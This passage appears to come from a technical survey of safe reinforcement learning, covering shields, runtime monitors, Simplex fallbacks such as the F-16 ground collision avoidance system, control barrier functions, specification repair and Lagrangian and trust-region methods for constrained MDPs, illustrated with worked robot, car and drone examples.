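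Replacement with a failsafe controller requires identifying only one safe action, while masking requires identifying most or all of them. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make this problem unsolvable, so they had to keep earlier solutions or a failsafe controller as a backup. Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of its safe set, with few safe actions at the next step.

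The designer must also decide which action the agent should learn from. If the robot chooses the fast walk and the shield sends it on the detour, the robot earns 5 points and could credit them to either action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the shield carried out. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, however, this made training with replacement worse. Crediting the agent's own choice and deducting a penalty each time the shield stepped in worked better. Crediting the executed action especially harmed PPO, a common learning algorithm that assumes its training data come from its own current policy.

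### A benchmark with one shared safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five standard learning algorithms, counting continuous-action and discrete-action PPO separately, and trained each configuration ten times. For each task, all the shields used the same precomputed set of safe states, and the quadrotor's set allowed for bounded random disturbances. No shielded agent violated the constraints, but the unshielded agents violated them during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

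The table gives average results over 30 test episodes for quadrotor agents trained with three of the five algorithms. TD3 is another common learning algorithm. Rewards closer to zero are better. The shielded agents here trained without a penalty for interventions.

| Algorithm | No shield | Violation rate without shield | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 94% | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
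| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

All the shields were equally safe because they used the same knowledge. The choice between masking, replacement and projection affected only how well the agent learned, and each method worked best for one of these algorithms. Replacement did best on average over all five. In one case, the agent without a shield did as well as any shielded agent and had no violations by the end of training, so shielding does not always improve the final policy.

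How the agent learned from the shield's interventions could matter more than the type of shield. On the pendulum, a continuous PPO agent with projection scored −1.14 when it credited the executed action, and the shield still corrected 76% of its steps after training. When trained with a penalty instead, the agent scored −0.07 and needed no corrections.

These are small problems. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor has six. Krasowski and colleagues say their way of representing the safe set requires too much computation for larger systems.

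### Allowing a little risk

A worst-case shield treats a one-in-a-million event as if it were certain. If no action is safe against everything the environment might do, such a shield cannot be built. A drone, for example, may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. A *probabilistic shield* uses a model with probabilities and blocks only actions that are too risky.

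Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible. For a lookahead of *h* steps, the formula is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × m(*s′*, *h* − 1).

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and m(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the remaining *h* − 1 steps. A program computes m for one step, then for two, and so on up to *h*. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky actions.

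*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold with a simulated drone that delivers parcels among buildings. The wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell of the map, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings. The drones that were allowed a little risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one that was allowed none.

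Designers usually limit how far ahead a shield looks, because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. But a short lookahead can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. A car 39 metres from the cliff, braking as hard as it can, covers 37.5 metres in the next three seconds. A shield that looks only three seconds ahead therefore detects no risk, even though the car can no longer stop in time.

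### A limit on each action is not a limit on the run

Like every per-step limit, a threshold for single actions lets risk accumulate over a run. Suppose a longer delivery round passes ten ledges, each with its own detour. Each slow walk has a risk of 1%, since the robot could take the detour at all the remaining ledges. A 5% threshold allows all ten slow walks, and a robot that takes them all falls on 9.6% of its rounds. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* openly accepts this weakness. It favors a shield that ignores risks the agent has already survived, because shields that track past risk tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

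Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within the limit if the backup policy meets the limit from the start and the thresholds for all steps add up to no more than the limit. The designer still has to decide how to divide the limit among the steps. An equal split gives each of the ten ledges 0.5%, which blocks every slow walk. Giving 1.25% to each of the first four ledges allows four slow walks and then only detours.

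In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) let the agent decide how to use the risk allowance. Their shield adds to every state a number *q*, the risk the agent may still take from there. When the agent picks an action, it also picks a value of *q* for each state that might follow. The average of these values, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current *q*, and no value may be lower than the least risk achievable from that state. A robot that starts its round with *q* = 5% can walk slowly past five ledges and have about 0.1% left, enough to walk slowly past the sixth in about one round in ten.

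Any learning algorithm can train inside this shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit, and that the best policy inside the shield earns almost as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. The designer must supply the exact probabilities that matter for safety but doesn't need to know the rewards. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar allowance without a known model, though its conditions hold only approximately.

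The proof also depends on how the program computes the least achievable risk. The usual method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that give an upper bound instead.

### What caution costs the delivery robot

For the original robot, with its single ledge and a limit of 5% on falls, the three types of shield give different results.

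| Shield | Knowledge of the ledge | Best behaviour it allows | Chance of a fall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A fall is possible at any speed | Detour | 0 | 5 |
| 5% threshold for each action | Chance of a fall at each speed | Slow walk | 1% | 7.92 |
| 5% allowance for each run | Chance of a fall at each speed | Slow walk on 5 runs in 9, fast walk on 4 in 9 | 5% | 8.40 |

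The policy in the last row mixes the two ways of walking so that the risk equals the limit: 5/9 × 0.01 + 4/9 × 0.1 = 0.05. Its reward is 5/9 × 7.92 + 4/9 × 9 = 8.40, the highest possible within the limit. The threshold shield cannot produce this mixture because it evaluates the fast walk on its own and always blocks it.

An owner who accepts falls on 5% of runs therefore loses 3.40 points per run by using the worst-case shield. Of these, 2.92 points are lost because the probability of a fall is unknown, and the other 0.48 come from applying the limit to single actions. An owner who cannot accept any falls loses nothing by using this shield, since the detour is the only route that qualifies.

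Shields that allow more reward also need more accurate probabilities. Suppose the slow walk really has a 2% chance of a fall. The worst-case shield still prevents every fall, and the threshold shield still keeps the risk well within the limit. But the robot that uses its full risk allowance now falls on 5.6% of runs, because it left no margin for error.

### The cost of computing a shield

Finding the winning region takes time proportional to the size of the game, and every new feature multiplies that size. A model with six features of ten values each has a million states, and four more features bring it to ten billion. Abstractions therefore leave out details such as the temperature or the drone's destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. For systems with continuous states,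 Krasowski and colleagues cite one exact method as infeasible beyond four state variables.

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including those the agent never visits. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute risks while the agent is running, and only for states it could soon reach. They tested this on two-player Snake, where a snake can turn only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program works out the risk of each exit from the next crossing, allowing for every move the other snake might make. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took longer than a second. They cite an earlier shield for a similar setting, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute in advance.

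Computing time grows exponentially with the lookahead. At close to 30 steps, it averaged more than 10 seconds and could reach minutes. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee that a calculation will finish in time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait. It could suit a factory robot whose tasks take minutes, but not a car in traffic.

In one experiment, a simple learner with a shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the same learner without one. The researchers then removed the shield from more advanced agents to test whether they had learned to be safe. In most of these experiments, they behaved less safely than agents that had never had a shield. This happened even when the shielded agents had received a negative reward during training for every blocked action. They had never experienced the accidents the shield prevented, so the shield has to stay on after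 training.

Computing a shield becomes harder still when the agent sees only part of the state. A robot that cannot tell whether it is on the ledge or on level ground may take only actions that are safe in both places. Finding the best policy under such uncertainty is hard, and sometimes no algorithm can do it, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it can still be feasible to compute a conservative shield, which allows only some of the safe actions. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, reduce the computation needed by splitting the problem into smaller models, computing the shields in parallel, and passing information between them.

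### When the environment is a program

Researchers have studied shields for years but seldom used them in reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to two obstacles. Shielding software did not fit into the usual Python training programs, and somebody had to write a formal model of the environment, often in PRISM, a specialised language few machine learning researchers know. Their library TempestPy removes the first obstacle. The user still supplies the model, along with a property, such as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold, such as 0.05. A few lines of code compute the shield and attach it to the agent.

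For the second obstacle, they built MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. It generates the PRISM model from the environment's own definition, so the two are, in their words, "aligned by construction". In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. With a shield set to a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another world, an opponent patrols the grid. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

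In these worlds, the model covers everything the environment can do as long as the translation has no bugs, because the generator reads the same definition that determines all of the environment's behaviour. Generating the model this way saves a great deal of work and removes a common source of mistakes. But it does not show that anyone can write a correct model of a warehouse or a road, because the designer of a grid world already knows everything about that world.

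Pranger and Könighofer plan to generate models for Isaac Lab, a robotics library. A shield built from a simulated robot would guarantee that the robot does not fall in the simulator. To extend the guarantee to a real robot, someone would have to show that the simulator includes every slip and gust of wind that matters, or add enough uncertainty to the model to cover them. MiniGridSafe already adds such uncertainty for its opponents. The patrolling opponent follows a fixed route in the game, but the generated model lets it make any available move, so the shield would still work if the route changed.

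The method has the most potential where the real environment is also a program, because the source code then describes everything that can happen apart from outside inputs and hardware faults. But that description can be too large to analyse. TempestPy lists every state of the model, so it only works for small state spaces, and ordinary software has vastly more states than a grid world. To shield an agent that works in such software, a designer would still need an abstraction that keeps little beyond what matters for safety.

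## What can a runtime monitor do with rules but little or no model?

Without a good enough model of a program's environment to compute a shield, a designer can still write rules and check them while the program runs. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a program that must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule is an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". A FileRead step moves it from the first state to the second, where any Send step breaks the rule.

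### Three verdicts

After each step, a monitor gives one of three verdicts: "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation keeps it, and "not yet known" otherwise. To build the monitor, a program translates the rule and its negation into two automata and marks each state from which the automaton can still accept some infinite continuation. The running monitor only has to track the current states and check whether they are marked. It reports "violated" if none of the current states in the rule's automaton is marked, and "satisfied" if none in the negation's automaton is.

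The first two verdicts are final, but "not yet known" can last forever. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) classifies formulas by the verdicts they allow. In the table, F means "eventually" and GF means "again and again".

| Rule | Formula | Can the monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never falls | G ¬fall | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually arrives | F arrive | Yes | No |
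| The robot keeps returning to its dock | GF dock | No | No |

A monitor can never give a verdict on the last rule, because no finite record can settle it. For systems that behave randomly, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction eventually becomes correct, and the confidence score then grows without limit.

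### A forbidden step and a doomed one

Suppose that at 11:00 a program asks an outside server to upload the program's working folder at noon, and nobody can cancel the request. The upload counts as a Send. At 11:30 the program tries to read a secret file into that folder.

| Time | Step | Monitor with only the rule | Monitor that also has a model of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Program requests the upload | Not yet known | Not yet known |
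| 11:30 | Program tries to read the file | Not yet known; allows it | Violation would be unavoidable; refuses it |
| 12:00 | Server uploads the folder | Violated | Not yet known; the file was never read |

If the program itself had tried to send a message at 11:45, the first monitor would have blocked it. But the monitor could not detect that reading the file would lead to a violation. It treats any sequence of future events as possible, including one with no Send, so it still classed the rule as possible to keep.

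Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, built a monitor of the second kind and tested it on a simulated rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. According to the model, the rover must return to the entrance and abort its mission after any high reading. In one run, the monitor reported at the ninth event that the rover could no longer complete its mission, two events before the rover aborted.

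Looking ahead in this way takes computing time. The monitor needed about 2 milliseconds per event for the rover. For an artificial model with 200 states, it needed more than six minutes of preparation and then about 700 milliseconds per event. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation and suggest faster replacements.

### What stopping a program can enforce

A monitor that can halt a program can prevent violations as well as report them. Schneider proved that halting can enforce only safety specifications, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. The monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far. If those steps violate the specification, it cannot allow them on the chance that a later step will make up for them, because the program might stop before then.

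Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery. But it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. A monitor that can only halt a program also cannot exactly enforce a rule that the program leaks no information about a secret. Whether the program leaks depends on what it would have done with a different secret, and a single run does not show that.

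A monitor also cannot enforce some safety specifications. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because after three ticks without a delivery, the fourth breaks the rule even if the monitor has halted the program.

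Even a monitor without a model depends on some prior knowledge. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the monitor has to recognise them all. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor.

### Adding a fallback

Halting is often a poor response for a machine. An aircraft, for example, keeps moving after its controls freeze. The Simplex architecture therefore pairs a capable but unverified main controller with a simpler, verified fallback, and a switching rule gives the fallback control when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to design the switching rule so that the fallback takes over early enough to keep the system safe.

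A monitor can compute the set of safe states in advance, or it can simulate the fallback controller at every step. With simulation, the main controller keeps control only if the fallback, starting from the next state, would break no rule and would end in a state where the system can safely remain. For example, a car can park, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Because the simulation has to end in such a state, passing this check shows that the system can stay safe indefinitely, even if the simulation covers only a few seconds.

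The car in the earlier example approaches a cliff at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the rule runs once a second, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres from the edge, because it will still have 40 metres left at the next check, but at 59 metres it has to brake.

The switching rule requires a model of how the car brakes but not of the main controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. The rule predicts only one manoeuvre, braking, whereas a game-based shield accounts for everything the agent could do later. This makes the rule more cautious, because the car might still be able to swerve after it is too late to brake.

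Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation checked only at separate moments can miss a brief violation between them, and that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. The fallback also protects only what its rules cover. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that such systems mostly prevent collisions and similar immediate dangers. A car using one can still run out of time or fuel before it finishes its route.

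### A fallback on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected positions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS starts a recovery at the last instant. This fallback rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

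In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor radioed three times for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

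In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that crashes into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a cautious switching rule would keep interrupting them. Switching late requires accurate knowledge of the terrain, the aircraft's position and its response to the controls. Engineers can supply this knowledge because the ground stays still and the recovery is always the same manoeuvre. The system cannot use its map to avoid obstacles the map omits.

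### Adding equations of motion

A Simplex system waits until the last moment to intervene, then overrides the main controller completely. A designer who has equations for how each action changes the state can instead correct actions gradually. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it.

Suppose that the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action. Then *h* is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action that satisfies

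∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly well inside the safe set but not at all at the edge, where *h* = 0, so the system cannot leave.

At every step, a filter looks for the action closest to the one the main controller wants:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖², subject to the inequality above and the physical limits on *u*.

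This is a form of the projection described in the previous section. Because the inequality is linear in *u*, the projection is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

For the car, let *d* be the distance to the edge, *v* the speed and *u* the acceleration, with brakes that can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/10, so the designer can use *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *u*/5), and the inequality becomes

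*u* ≤ 5(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

The table shows the result at 20 metres per second with γ = 0.5, when the main controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 3. The Simplex column assumes that the switching rule runs continuously.

| Distance to the edge | Margin *h* | Acceleration with the filter | Acceleration with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 | 3 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 3 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | 3 |
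| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

Finding *h* is the hard part. The designer has to include the stopping distance. Using *h* = *d* does not work, because its rate of change is −*v* whatever the driver does with the pedals at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe programs that can find suitable functions for systems with polynomial equations, though they need a moderate to large amount of computation. A later section covers learning *h* from data.

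Even with a good *h*, the filter can fail to find an action when several constraints conflict (infeasibility) or leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle (deadlock). *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists both among the open problems for such filters.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Suppose the car's brakes are worn and slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, not the 5 that the model assumes. The Simplex system starts braking with 40 metres left, and the model predicts a speed of 15 metres per second after one second. The car is actually doing 16, with 22 metres left, and needs 32 metres to stop. Comparing the predicted speed with the observed one reveals the fault, but too late for the car to stop in time. The barrier filter brakes earlier, but its gentle braking does not show whether full braking works.

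Nathan Fulton and André Platzer build this comparison into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). The designer models the controller's choices and the physics, then uses a theorem prover to show that the combination is safe. The proof yields two monitors. One checks that the proof covers each action, and the other checks that the modeled physics allows each observed change of state.

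As long as the second monitor finds no mismatch, the agent may choose only verified actions. After a mismatch, the proof no longer shows that those actions are safe or that the others are dangerous, so the agent may also try actions outside the verified set. It can then look for a way out of a situation the designer did not foresee, but it is not guaranteed to find one.

Ferrando and colleagues' monitor gives the two kinds of failure different verdicts. If the rover drives on to another waypoint after a high radiation reading, it has departed from the model. The monitor then reports "rejected" instead of "violated" and stops making predictions, because they depend on the rover following the model.

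A monitor can also act before the mismatch occurs. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) treat everything missing from the model as a disturbance. They compute a set of states in which a controller can keep the system safe against any disturbance within an assumed range. As the system moves, a statistical model estimates the disturbance from observations and adjusts the range. The safety controller takes over at the edge of the safe set, and also when the observations cast doubt on the range.

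Fisac and colleagues prove that if the disturbance is currently inside the range, it will stay there for at least

Δ*t* = (distance from the disturbance to the edge of the range) / (fastest rate at which that distance can shrink).

If the distance is 0.6 units and can shrink by at most 0.3 units per second, the model remains reliable for at least two seconds. To calculate this, the designer must know how abruptly the disturbance can vary from one state to another and how fast the state can change.

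In a test of the method, a quadrotor never crashed while learning to fly up and down near the ground, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. When a fan blew air at it, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed region. Without the online check, the disturbance could drive it into the ground even under a safety controller designed to tolerate disturbances.

Retreating helps if the model still works somewhere nearby. A damaged propeller would cause trouble wherever the quadrotor flew.

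### Repairing a broken specification

Another response to a mismatch is to change the specification and continue. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for specifications that state their assumptions explicitly. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". Both parts can contain starting conditions, rules for each step, and events that must keep happening. Computing a shield is much easier for this restricted form of temporal logic than for unrestricted formulas.

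One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

When the environment breaks an assumption, a monitor detects this and pauses the agent. A learning program then weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. If a second program finds that the system can no longer keep all its guarantees, it produces an example of how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses these examples to weaken the guarantees until a new shield is possible. In the mine example, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

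In tests where methane and high water could coincide, agents with this adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every run. Agents with a fixed shield that let them act freely whenever the original guarantees conflicted failed in every run, but earned slightly more reward. However, the repaired rules allow the water to stay high while methane is present, so a run in which the mine floods during a long leak would still count as a success. Giving up pumping instead of methane safety also relies on a judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

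Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is consistent with what has happened and that the new shield can enforce it from the current state. The new guarantees hold only while the new assumptions do, and they may be weaker than the old ones. The monitor also cannot detect violations of some assumptions. For example, to ensure that high water eventually clears, the specification assumes that methane is repeatedly absent for at least two steps in a row. Like the rule about the robot's dock, this assumption can never produce a "violated" verdict, so the monitor can only warn that the wait has been long.

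The second test used Seaquest, with the submarine's oxygen starting at 64 units. The designer assumed the oxygen would fall by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two per step once it reached 48. The repair dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at two of the depths and preserved the rule that oxygen must never run out. Agents with the adaptive shield obeyed that rule in every test run, while agents with the original shield always broke it.

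The timing of the fault helped, because the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. It can dive to 92 units and rises 4 per step, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps. That uses 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate, and 48 were left. If the fault had begun at 40 units of oxygen, a submarine at the bottom would have run out 12 units below the surface. No repair could then have kept the oxygen rule, even though the original shield would have classed the position as safe.

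Computing the repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues note that the repeated exchange between the two programs could be a bottleneck for large specifications. A game can be paused until the new shield is ready, but a real submarine keeps using oxygen while its agent is paused. It would need a fallback in the meantime that doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed.

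## How do learned constraint methods work, and how well do they hold?

A designer who has no model of the environment may still be able to put a number on harm. For the delivery robot, each fall can cost 1, and the owner can limit the average cost per run. A constrained MDP adds such costs and limits to an ordinary MDP. The agent then looks for a policy π that solves

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*,

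where *J*(π) is the expected total reward of a run, *J*_c(π) is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit. Nothing in this problem blocks an action. The agent has to learn from the costs it incurs how to keep their average below the limit.

### A price on cost

The most common solution is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent for cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe its multiplier λ as the price of violating a constraint. The agent maximises

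*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*J*_c(π) − *d*).

While λ is fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of *r* − λ*c* at each step. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(*J*_c(π) − *d*)).

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, and α sets how quickly the weight changes. The designer chooses only the limit, and the algorithm searches for a weight that enforces it.

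For the robot, the limit *d* is 0.05. Walking fast scores 9 − 0.1λ and walking slowly scores 7.92 − 0.01λ, so both score 7.80 when λ = 12. The robot walks fast and falls on 10% of its runs if λ is slightly lower, and walks slowly and falls on 1% if λ is slightly higher. The best policy within the limit is still to walk fast on 4 runs in 9 and slowly on the rest, which gives an average reward of 8.40. But every mixture of the two speeds scores the same at λ = 12, so setting λ alone does not make the robot choose the best one.

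If the designer knew all the transition probabilities, a computer could find this mixture directly. Kushwaha and colleagues formulate the problem with an unknown *x*(*s*, *a*) for how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so standard software can solve the problem as a linear program. Because of this linearity, if the problem is finite and the limit is attainable, some penalty per unit of cost makes the best value of *L* equal to the highest reward possible within the limit. For the robot, that value is 7.80 + 12 × 0.05 = 8.40.

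### Why the policy swings back and forth

Suppose α = 10 and the penalty weight starts at 0. While the robot walks fast, each update adds 10 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.5, so the weight reaches 12 after 24 updates. But a real learner changes its behaviour gradually. If the robot needs another 20 updates to switch to slow walking, the weight climbs to 22. Slow walking then lowers the weight by 0.4 per update, and the robot again responds 20 updates late.

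| Updates | Price | Behaviour | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | rises from 0 to 22 | Fast walk | 10% |
| 45–89 | falls from 22 to 4 | Slow walk | 1% |
| 90–125 | rises from 4 to 22 | Fast walk | 10% |
| 126–170 | falls from 22 to 4 | Slow walk | 1% |

After the first 44 updates, the robot repeats a cycle of 45 slow updates and 36 fast ones. It therefore walks fast 4/9 of the time and falls on 5% of its runs on average. The average is right, but the robot never has a policy with a 5% risk. If training stops at update 120, the owner receives a robot that falls on 10% of its runs.

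Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover a mixture of all the policies from training. To use that mixture, an engineer has to store every policy and pick one at random, and the one picked may badly violate the constraint. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, which these guarantees do not cover.

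### What a limit on the average allows

A policy that keeps its average cost within a limit may still exceed that limit on many individual runs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of trained policies on a simulated swimmer with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One policy had an average cost of 22.4 but went over 25 in 28% of episodes.

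Discounting can weaken the limit further. In most of the theory, a cost *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts as 0.049, so a robot certain to fall then still meets a discounted limit of 0.05.

Kushwaha and colleagues list quantities that need a limit at every step instead, such as the pressure in a reactor, the dose of a drug and the torque on a robot's joint.

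### Steadier prices

Zhang and colleagues trace the swings to the fact that the plain multiplier adds up all past violations. In control theory this is an integral controller, and it reacts slowly because the old violations keep the price high after the cost has fallen. A PID controller, a standard device in industry, adds two faster terms:

λ = max(0, *K*_P *g* + *K*_I Σ*g* + *K*_D Δ*g*).

Here *g* is the current excess *J*_c − *d*, Σ*g* is the sum of past excesses, and Δ*g* is the latest change in *g*. The designer chooses the three weights *K*. When the robot switches to walking slowly, *g* drops from 0.05 to −0.04. With *K*_P = 100, this lowers the penalty multiplier by 9 at once, whereas the plain update would need 23 rounds. But if the robot estimates a 10% risk of falling from 100 runs, the estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and that error alone moves the multiplier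 by 3. The weights therefore need careful tuning.

Zhang and colleagues propose active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which also estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the penalty weight and compensates for it. ADRC starts with a target near the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it, deliberately allowing some violations early in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost ends up close to the limit, but the proof doesn't cover single episodes. It also assumes a simplified model where the penalty weight acts directly on the cost and everything else is a disturbance that changes at a bounded rate. Nobody knows that bound in advance, so the working algorithm sets its main parameter from the costs it observes.

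Lu and colleagues stop the policy from jumping by adding a penalty on the square of the excess. While the robot is over its limit, it maximises

*J*(π) − λ*g* − (β/2)*g*².

Suppose the penalty for a fall is 10, slightly too low. Under the plain method, the robot would always walk fast. With β = 1,000, it does best by walking fast on 47% of its runs, and it falls on 5.2% of all runs.

Lu and colleagues prove that this method's last policy comes within ε of both the best reward and the limit. The number of gradient computations grows like 1/ε⁶, so a tolerance ten times tighter may take a million times as many. For problems with finitely many states, the proof assumes that a run can start in any state, and it does not account for errors from learning from samples. Their neural-network version performed about as well as established methods, but the proof does not cover it. The proof also does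 not cover accidents that happen before the last policy is reached.

### Small steps within the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, known as CPO, that builds the limit into every update. CPO uses data from the current policy π to predict how a similar policy π′ would do. The prediction relies on the *advantage* *A*(*s*, *a*), which is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state. *A*_c is the same quantity for cost. In the form given by *TRC* (2023), each update solves

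maximise E[*w A*]
subject to *J*_c(π) + E[*w A*_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ *d* and average KL(π, π′) ≤ δ.

The weight *w* = π′(*a*|*s*)/π(*a*|*s*) adjusts the old data to the new policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the predicted reward has the correct value and slope at the current policy. The prediction becomes less reliable further from that policy, so δ keeps the new policy within a small *trust region*.

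Unlike the plain Lagrangian method, CPO can settle on the robot's best mixture. If the robot walks fast on 40% of its runs, it falls on 4.6% of all runs. The next update can raise the share of fast walks only to 44%, where the predicted risk reaches the limit. If the robot starts by walking fast on 90% of its runs, however, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the limit.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a bound on how far an update can exceed the constraint limit. An update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, so the paper's algorithm, CPO, takes larger ones and satisfies the constraint only approximately. A bound from Zhang and colleagues shows how loose such guarantees can be. With a trust region of size δ, one update changes the expected cost by at most 2*B*√(2δ)/(1 − γ), where *B* is the highest possible cost of a run. With their setting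 of δ = 0.02 and a typical γ of 0.99, this comes to 40*B*, far more than any run can cost, so the bound rules nothing out. To bring it below *B*, δ would have to be more than 1,600 times smaller.

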